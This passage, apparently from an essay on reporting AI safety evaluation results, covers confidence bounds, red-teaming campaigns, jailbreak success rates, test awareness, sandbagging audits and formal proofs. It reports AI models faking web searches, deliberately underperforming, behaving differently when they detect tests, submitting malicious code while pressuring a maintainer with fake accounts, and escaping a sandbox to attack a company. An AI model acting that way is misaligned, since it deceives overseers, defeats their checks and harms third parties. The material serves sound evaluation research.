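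| Procedure | A fixed list of prompts or an adaptive search; whether the model has trained on the prompts | Fixed list, new to the model |
| Unit | Prompt, response, session or campaign | Prompt |
| Count | Failures and cases, in that unit | 0 of 520 |
| Repeats | Responses per prompt | 1 |
| Clusters | Number and size; ρ and its source | 52 templates of 10; ρ = 0.1, from an earlier model |
| Grader | Share of known failures caught | 95 of 100 |
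| Positive control | Failure rate of a model known to have the fault | 31% |
| Standard | The rate to exclude, chosen before the test | 1%, at 95% confidence |
| Upper bound | Exact figure, then adjusted for clusters and grader | 0.57%; about 0.9% after both adjustments |
| Link to real use | How the prompts compare with real ones; signs that the model recognised the test | Not measured |

The evidence would support saying, "Our grader found no harmful answers to 520 new phishing requests. After allowing for repeated templates and harmful answers the grader may have missed, we estimate with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers to requests like these is below 1%."

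The row about training is there because developers often fix the failures they find and then run the test again. If they used the test prompts to make the fix, a clean second run shows that the fix worked on those prompts, but it does not count as a fresh sample.

### From test prompts to real use

The weak point of that sentence is "requests like these". Kaur argues that a model could fail only on a group of prompts that almost never appears in the test but makes up most of real use. The test would then show few or no failures, even though the model fails on most real requests. No number of test prompts can rule this out without an assumption linking the test to real use.

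To see how much depends on that assumption, Kaur compared AdvBench and another public test suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. Their designers intended them to represent real attacks, and how well they do so remains open because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

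Sampling from real use makes the assumption less demanding. Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and used the rates to forecast how often each would occur after release. Once the model was released, they ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts.

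Forecasts and later rates were strongly correlated across three releases (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between their test environment and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, so it would not have reflected the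 error caused by these differences.

The same graders produced both the forecasts and the later rates, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the graders were right. A grader that missed half of all lies before release would probably miss a similar share afterwards.

Outside evaluators usually can't access a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. An outsider can therefore make a rough forecast, at least for ordinary chat.

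### When a model recognises the test

Models may also detect a test and behave differently, which threatens the linking assumption. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of their simulated ones. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

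This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it thinks about being tested while working. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Even this figure can mislead, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The news site Forkast reports that the testing company Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less often.

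A model that recognizes a safety test does not necessarily look safer in it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models acting as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six made the right decision less often in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose.

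Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling the agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the true purpose of the test shifted the success rate substantially in one direction, and telling them a false purpose shifted it substantially in the other. So for these models, what they thought a test measured mattered more than knowing that it was a test.

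A small experiment by peralice found a larger effect in one newer model. The prompt described a task with an opportunity to cheat, and peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. The result does not necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added line also gave a hint about what the test measured.

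Developers now report how often models recognize tests, but the size of the effect on behavior is harder to find. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports using interpretability tools to look for signs that the model had treated a situation as a test and let that shape a choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

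A tester can measure how much recognising the test affects the model's behaviour by running the same cases with and without cues that give the test away, and reporting both rates. A cruder method is to count only the cases in which the model showed no sign of recognising the test. If it recognised 200 of 520 prompts, the remaining 320 clean results give an upper bound of 0.93% on the failure rate. That bound applies only to the kind of prompt the model did not recognise, which may exclude the most blatant requests.

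Failures need different treatment from clean results. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. If the model believed the maintainer was simulated, a developer could argue that the attack is weak evidence of how the model would behave in real use.

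Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this excuse by replaying the evaluation in simulation and examining the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

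The replays were simulations, which makes good behaviour in them harder to interpret than bad behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

In an earlier evaluation, UK AISI did well to give both its result and the two main reasons why the result may not carry over to real use. It reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 had spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It also said that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models' awareness of being tested had affected the result.

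### Very rare failures

Even a perfect sample of real use can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of one million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get around this by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that draws a refusal in one test may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and estimate it by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model.

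Jones and colleagues then look at the riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. They assume it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. This example uses two points, but Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts.

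The tests of the method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, and Claude models from 2024. Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to estimate the risk for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. In tests of the riskiest prompt, the method's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. A test with no failures therefore provides more information than a count of zero, if someone measures how close each prompt came to failure.

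A forecast like this needs its own line in the label, because it depends on the assumed shape of the tail as well as on the sample. Jones and colleagues checked it for at most a thousandfold increase in scale. They also assumed that prompts in real use come from the same source as the test prompts, an assumption that would fail if attackers adapted to the model.

Engineers met the same limits with flight-control software, where the target was less than one failure in a billion hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not establish this reliability. By the rule of three, showing it at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

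Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They found that, for someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a period without failures gives only about an even chance that the next period of equal length will also be free of them. Likewise for prompts, if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of no failure in the next N prompts after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). After 520 clean prompts, that is 50% for another 520 and about 0.05% for the next million. Most developers have reason to start out more hopeful, but that reason has to come from something other than the test, such as knowledge of how the system was built.

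A language model can be tested much faster than an aircraft because a developer can run millions of prompts in parallel, but its use can grow just as easily. Jones and colleagues note that deployed models answer billions of queries a day. A million clean results, all independent and correctly graded, would put the failure rate below three in a million. A rate of three in a million would still produce 3,000 failures in one billion queries.

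The failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently, a point Butler and Finelli made about redundant software. Suppose a model produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests and a separate filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If those failures were independent, a harmful answer would get through once in a million requests. But a request strange enough to cause the model to fail may well cause the filter to fail too. Confirming the one-in-a-million figure by testing the pair together would take about three million requests without a failure, as many as for a single safeguard.

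## Claims that rest on a search that found nothing

When Anthropic writes that it has found no critical-severity jailbreak in Claude Opus 5.5, it is reporting the outcome of a search. The testers' skill at finding jailbreaks matters more than the number of prompts they tried. Two rates describe that skill. The detection rate is how often a search finds a fault that exists, and the false-alarm rate is how often it appears to find one that doesn't.

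### How much a clean search is worth

Kaur combines the two rates in a likelihood ratio. Let q₁ be the chance that a search turns up a failure in an unacceptably risky model, and q₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. After a search that found nothing, the ratio is:

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

In Kaur's first example, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1. The search then has a 10% chance of finding nothing if the model is risky and a 90% chance if it is acceptable, so finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. Kaur measures this in bits, each of which doubles the odds, and a factor of nine is 3.17 bits. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same strength of evidence when distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

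In her second example, q₁ is still 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85, so the search finds something in almost every model. Finding nothing is then nearly as unusual for an acceptable model (15%) as for a risky one (10%), and it shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, or 0.58 bits. Five such searches give 2.92 bits, less than one search from the first example. If the odds start even, the chance that the model is risky falls to 10% after one clean search of the first kind, and to 40% after one of the second.

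A low detection rate weakens the evidence from a clean result much more than a modest false-alarm rate does. If a search detects half of all faults, finding nothing can at most double the odds that there is no fault. With a detection rate of 0.9, finding nothing multiplies those odds by nine when the false-alarm rate is 10% and by ten when it is zero.

Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula. To measure a real detection rate, someone has to run the search on a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches catch them, and that nobody can weigh a null result without this rate. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Where nobody can estimate it, Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value, which is the cautious choice.

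### Why a hundred probes make one trial

The probes in a campaign build on one another, so they tend to fail or succeed together. If the tester's idea cannot work, a hundred variations on it will all fail for the same reason, and if it begins to work, later probes are much more likely to succeed than the first. The probes are also not a sample from a population of prompts, so a result of "0 of 100" does not support the 3% upper bound that the formula for a sample would give.

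The formula works if each whole campaign counts as one case. One clean campaign gives an upper bound of 95%, at 95% confidence, on the share of similar campaigns that would succeed. Five clean campaigns lower the bound to 45%, and it takes 59 to get below 5%. Kaur counts a campaign as a new trial only if someone runs the procedure again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the earlier attempt.

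A second campaign can add less evidence than the formula suggests, even if it is independent of the first. If a detection rate of 90% means that each campaign has a 90% chance of finding any given fault, two campaigns would both miss it 1% of the time. But the same rate could mean that campaigns always find nine kinds of fault out of ten and never find the tenth. A second campaign then adds nothing, and the chance of a miss stays at 10%.

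### Planting faults to measure detection

Real searches fall somewhere between these extremes. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs when the agent used ordinary chat, and in 58.0% when it had the most useful extra tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts.

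Detection rates varied widely between faults, which the averages do not show. The agent with ordinary chat spotted one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, but on one model with a bias against AI regulation, it found the bias in only 1 of 16. Another run with the same method would probably have missed that bias, whereas two of the other tools each found it in 15 of 16 runs. A developer with the budget for a second campaign should therefore usually change the method as well as the tester.

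The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded on 51.3% of runs with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. With models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training, it succeeded on 22.2%. Even with no false alarms, a search that found nothing would lower the odds that a model has the behaviour by a factor of 2.1 at the higher rate and 1.3 at the lower. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which planted faults best resemble those of future models, so a developer should test a search on several kinds of planted fault.

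On the hardest models, the agent was less successful with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone. Agents ignored useful tools, or followed misleading output instead of asking questions that would have worked. A long list of tools in a report is therefore weak evidence that the search was thorough.

*AuditBench* measures only detection, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent always had to guess. A smaller Anthropic experiment, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), also tested for false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, prepared two benign versions for comparison, and ran a light version of Anthropic's usual pre-release audit on all five. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs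 had two hours to classify them.

The researcher got all five right. The automated auditor's scores and summary pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because averages over thousands of transcripts hid the few that were damning. The researcher found those by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. The detection rate therefore applies to the whole procedure, including the researcher's work, and can't be cited for an audit that leaves out the manual reading.

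The samples are also very small. Finding three faults out of three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 37%, and no false alarms in two models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs also made no particular effort to hide. Treutlein and colleagues therefore conclude only that the audit would catch current Claude models if they were "overtly" trying to sabotage Anthropic, and a summary that omitted "overtly" would overstate their claim.

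### Models that hold back on purpose

Evaluators may also fail to find a dangerous capability because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators would notice. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three were benign, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

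In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours and could study the models but not train them. It caught Oak, missed Cedar and wrongly flagged all three benign models. It wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar but no longer flagged Oak, and it still suspected two of the benign models. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and so few models cannot yield a general detection rate. But in this game, acting on the team's only clean verdict from the first phase would have meant deploying a sandbagger.

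The game also shows how false alarms can lower the detection rate. The team had probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and using them would have somewhat improved its predictions. But the probes also reacted to some models' harmless habits, so the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

Training gave the most useful result. After training on a single correct demonstration of a task, the sandbagging models performed at their full level on it. Some benign models also improved, so improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. But a developer who wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training to remove possible sandbagging, but they caution that deliberately planted underperformance may be easier to undo than underperformance that a model develops by itself.

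*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looks for sandbagging in the pattern of a model's answers, using a statistic that measures how well a run fits the pattern expected of a genuine model. The chosen cutoff gives false alarms on 10% of 171 genuine models. In the plainest version of the experiment, the statistic caught 10 of 11 runs in which a model underperformed on targeted questions, close to Kaur's 0.9 and 0.1. When the model underperformed uniformly, it caught only two of 11. A clean result could be reported as "we tested for sandbagging and found none" in either case, but it shifts the odds about tenfold against the targeted kind and by a factor of just 1.1 against the uniform kind.

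*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test from clinical psychology. Someone who knows none of the answers to a multiple-choice test will score at about chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. Small language models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions, whatever the right answer was, instead of avoiding the right answers. A score that is not below chance is therefore poor evidence that such a model is trying its best.

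Asking a model whether it is sandbagging produces false alarms. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models. One model wrongly incriminated itself on three questions, and a smaller model did so on six.

All these rates come from models in which someone planted or prompted the fault. If the model under test recognises the search as a test and the control does not, the rate measured on the control overstates how likely the search is to find a fault in the model under test.

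### When attack success rates can be compared

Testers who do find failures often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge, usually an AI grader, counts as successful. Developers compare these rates to argue that a new safeguard works better than an old one, and researchers compare them to rank attack methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons mean little. In their view, a comparison is meaningful if the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

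One published comparison failed the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 tries at each harmful request, and a scoring model chose the most promising response. The second was judged once, on its final attempt. A request that succeeds on 1% of single tries would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

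To see how much the counting rule matters, one study put unaltered harmful requests to a model 50 times each, counted a request as successful if any of the 50 responses was, and got a rate of 83%. Another study, with a different judge, had reported 88% on that model for the best of 17 specialised methods. The counting rule can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because a developer who allows one try per request will report a far lower rate than attackers will achieve if they can keep trying. The label should state how many tries each request received and whether one success was enough.

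The second condition can fail when the requests are not clearly harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the set's ten prompts on political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly not in two, with seven borderline. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety.

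The judge can also distort the comparison, even if it is equally accurate on both systems. The expected success rate is:

(share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two systems both give harmful answers to half of all attacks, and the judge that labels their answers is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks 14 percentage points safer only because the judge makes different errors on it. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each method of attack.

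Even with two valid, comparable rates, we can't interpret a failed search without knowing how often the method breaks acceptable models. Kaur points out that a method that breaks 90% of unsafe models may also break 90% of acceptable ones, and then its failure to break a particular model is not evidence either way.

### Results that go out of date

A search that finds no failures shows only that those searchers could not find any at that time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Stronger tests defeated all 12, with attack success rates above 90% for most.

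Searchers can also be AI models, which improve quickly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but two later OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

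If a company had tested the network only with GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have written "GPT-5.6 Sol did not break in", and that would still be true. Writing "AI models cannot break in" would have been an overclaim even before the later runs proved it false. Those runs do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the models, because the models had their cyber safeguards switched off and a setup error gave them extra starting access.

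A null result for one version of a model may not hold for a later version with the same name. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed an easier range in three of ten attempts but had not completed a second, Cooling Tower. It stated the budget, 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), and cautioned that the failure did not prove inability. UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model), which completed both ranges. A short search can also miss a capability that the tested version already has. At a success rate of three in ten, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have seen no success about a third of the time.

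Developers can word their claims to allow for what a search may have missed. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote of the model that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Critical is the highest cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. This wording avoids treating an incomplete search as evidence of absence, and "at this time" limits the claim to the date it was made. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical by the time it launched the model.

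### How other fields state the effort

Security engineers, safe makers and cryptographers have long had to describe things that nobody has broken yet. They state what effort has failed to break the thing, or what assumption their claim depends on.

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards. Evaluators look for ways to attack the product and rate each one by adding up points for five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. On the scale evaluators have used for many years, an attack that takes up to a month scores 4 points for time. If it also needs an expert (6), restricted design information (3), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4), the total is 18, which is in the "moderate" band (14 to 19). If this is the easiest attack the evaluators can find, the product resists attackers one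 level down, at "enhanced-basic", but not those of moderate ability.

The certificate therefore covers a stated class of attacker, and the evaluators record any weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit. Most of the factors also apply to AI. Knowledge might mean knowing how the safeguards work, access might mean the number of attempts before the developer closes the account, and equipment might mean a computing budget or the help of another model. The rating is still a failed-search claim because it depends on the evaluators having found the easiest attack.

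UL, an American testing organisation, rates a safe TL-30 if its door withstands skilled testers with common hand and power tools for 30 minutes, counting only the time they spend working on the safe. For a TRTL-30 rating, the testers may also use cutting torches. Neither rating means that the safe is unbreakable, but an owner can use the number of minutes to decide how quickly guards must respond to an alarm. Similarly, if an AI safeguard held for 40 hours of skilled effort, its developer could show that monitoring would detect and block an attacker sooner than that.

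Cryptographers distinguish what they have proved from what they assume and from what has survived attack. In 1949 Claude Shannon published a proof that a one-time pad keeps a message perfectly secret if the key is random, at least as long as the message, and never reused. Many other systems have a conditional proof, which shows that anyone who could break the system could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers assume is hard, such as factoring large numbers. The widely used cipher AES has neither kind of proof. People trust it because experts have tried publicly for decades to break it and have found no practical attack.

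Cryptographers also report how close the attacks came. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and its designers knew of attacks on versions with up to six rounds. They used ten for the shortest key and published the difference as a safety margin. AI testers could likewise report that they got past two of a system's three safeguards, which is more informative than saying only that they failed.

A method that has survived years of attempts to break it can still fail suddenly. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for an American encryption standard, in about an hour on a single processor core. The method behind SIKE had gone unbroken since 2011.

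### The label for a failed search

These conventions and the experiments with planted faults suggest eight fields for the label. The example is the second team's first-phase search of Cedar in Taylor and colleagues.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Who or what searched; skill; independence from the developer | Three or four researchers with no knowledge of how the other team made the models |
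| Access | Weights, written reasoning, safeguard design, permission to train | Weights and transcripts; no training |
| Effort | Hours, attempts or computing cost; number of independent campaigns | 160 person-hours for five models; one campaign |
| Tools | Methods used, and important ones left out | Reading transcripts, prompting, probes; no training methods |
| Stopping rule | What ended the search, and who decided this beforehand | Time limit in the rules of the game |
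| Control result | Known faults found and clean models flagged | Missed one of two sandbaggers in a trial with simpler models |
| Date | When the search took place, and on which version | 2025; final-game version of Cedar |
| Trigger | What would require a new search | Permission to train the model |

With this label, the team could have written: "We spent 160 person-hours across five models, without training any of them, and found no convincing evidence that Cedar was sandbagging. In an earlier trial, we missed one of two simpler sandbagging models." Few readers would have approved Cedar for deployment based on that evidence.

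Evaluators' access can differ between models within a single report. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They state that they could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of GPT-5. A finding of no sabotage by GPT-5 would therefore come from a weaker search, even if all four models faced the same scenarios.

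The stopping rule can determine the result. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429. If AISI had capped each run at $400, it would have recorded more than half of those successes as failures. A clean result is also weaker evidence if the search ended because the money ran out than if it ended because several skilled testers ran out of ideas, although the latter is harder to verify. If the testers stopped because the developer had fixed everything they reported, the clean result rests only on any searching done after the last fix.

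The trigger should be an event that someone will notice, such as a new checkpoint, a change to the safeguards, a published attack on a similar system or a new kind of access. For Cedar, the trigger was gaining access to train the models, after which the team caught it within another 80 person-hours. For a safeguard or a network, the release of a more capable model should also be a trigger, because attackers can use it even if the defender has changed nothing.

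## Claims that rest on a proof or certificate

A search that finds no fault does not show that a better search would find none. In July 2026 OpenAI ran AI agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment that it had tested and validated. The agents combined several previously unknown flaws and escaped through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, use this breach to explain what tests leave unsettled. Logicians write Π₁ for a claim about every case and Σ₁ for a claim that some case exists. Calling the environment safe is a Π₁ claim that no input ever leads to an escape, and each passed test settles only one input.

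A proof can cover every input without checking each one. It usually does this with an invariant, a property that is true when the program starts, stays true after every step and rules out the failure. Suppose an AI agent can send email only through a filter, which puts a message in the outbox only after finding the recipient on an approved list. The outbox starts empty and no step can add a message to an unapproved recipient, so it will never contain such a message, whatever the agent writes and however long it runs.

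In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever do a certain thing. The theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular program, so Kang and Kim say people misread it when they conclude, as they sometimes do, that nobody can prove software safe. But some safe programs cannot be proved safe, so failing to find a proof does not show that a program is unsafe. Kang and Kim advise developers to design a system so that a proof is possible, instead of building it first and then looking for one.

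### The form of a guarantee

Constructive guarantees share one form: for every input in domain D, system M satisfies specification S, given assumptions A.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* discusses lean-zip, a new version of the zlib compression library. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. One of the main theorems is that if lean-zip compresses any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompresses the result, the original comes back.

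Here D is all data under a gigabyte, M is the pair of functions that compress and decompress, and S is the requirement that the output equal the original. The assumptions, which are easier to forget, include that Lean accepts only valid proofs, that its compiler translates the program faithfully, and that its runtime (the supporting code every Lean program uses) has no bugs.

Summaries tend to reduce a proof or certificate to "verified" or "guaranteed correct". Those words can overstate what was proved if the specification omits the harm, the proof covers a narrower domain than real use, the checker is faulty, or the deployed system differs from the one in the proof, and all four have happened.

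### A specification that misses the harm

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system used in teaching. The main theorem limits what the system may print on its console. For example, if the user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of several listed errors. Much of the system has to work for this to hold.

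A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds. The theorem does not rule out one program reading another's data. Kaashoek and Zeldovich state both limits clearly, but a summary such as "xv6 is provably secure" would omit them.

The specification can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent whether all the parts were finished, and it replied that crash safety was not. The crash-safety theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, rather than the disk as the crash had left it. The theorem therefore showed nothing about recovery, although the checker had correctly accepted its proof. The problem was recorded in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

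Even a basic definition can be wrong. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example of a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs, whose definition of multiplication does not represent multiplication. Theorems that use the definition would then not be about multiplication. Terms like "harmful" are much harder to define than multiplication. The email filter above satisfies its specification even if the agent sends instructions for a weapon to an approved address.

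### A domain narrower than real use

The blogger who examined lean-zip removed its proofs and documentation and had a Claude agent attack the code by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of malformed inputs. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. But a 156-byte ZIP file with a declared size of several exabytes crashed the program. No theorems covered the code that reads ZIP headers. The round-trip theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, though people open files from other sources.

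In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in three formally verified distributed systems. They found 16 bugs, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

A claim about a whole product does not show which parts the proofs cover. Cryspen describes its cryptographic library, libcrux, as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reports that the firm sent Cryspen four sets of fixes in two days, some of them for security vulnerabilities. Symbolic Software is a critic of Cryspen, and the count alone does not show that any proof was wrong. A customer would need to ask which functions the proofs cover and whether the bugs were in those functions.

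### Faulty checkers and faulty arithmetic

A small program called the kernel checks every proof in Lean. According to *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, Lean's home page says the kernel guarantees "absolute correctness". *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* more carefully claims only "a very strong guarantee that a formally-specified claim has a formal proof".

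The difference mattered in July 2026, when a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, appeared online. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that the kernel accepted it and that Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms found none. An independent checker, nanoda, accepted it too. According to the release notes in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the kernel accepted the disproof because its checks on certain data types were incomplete. Nanoda had a different bug instead, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, had shown that a single proof could exploit both. Lean's developers released a fix three days after the disproof appeared.

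In September, Lean's developers closed three more routes to proving a false statement, all reported by an OpenAI researcher using the company's internal models. *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that nanoda, a second checker, also accepted the invalid proof from one of them. A second checker is still worth having, but as with two safeguards, nobody should multiply the failure rates as if they were independent. All three routes needed deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from a source the reader has no reason to trust.

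Reading the list of axioms catches some bad proofs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in how Lean cuts up strings of text. For an extreme position in the string, Lean's logical definition and the compiled code gave different answers. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the company could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and the axiom list showed that the proof also relied on the compiler.

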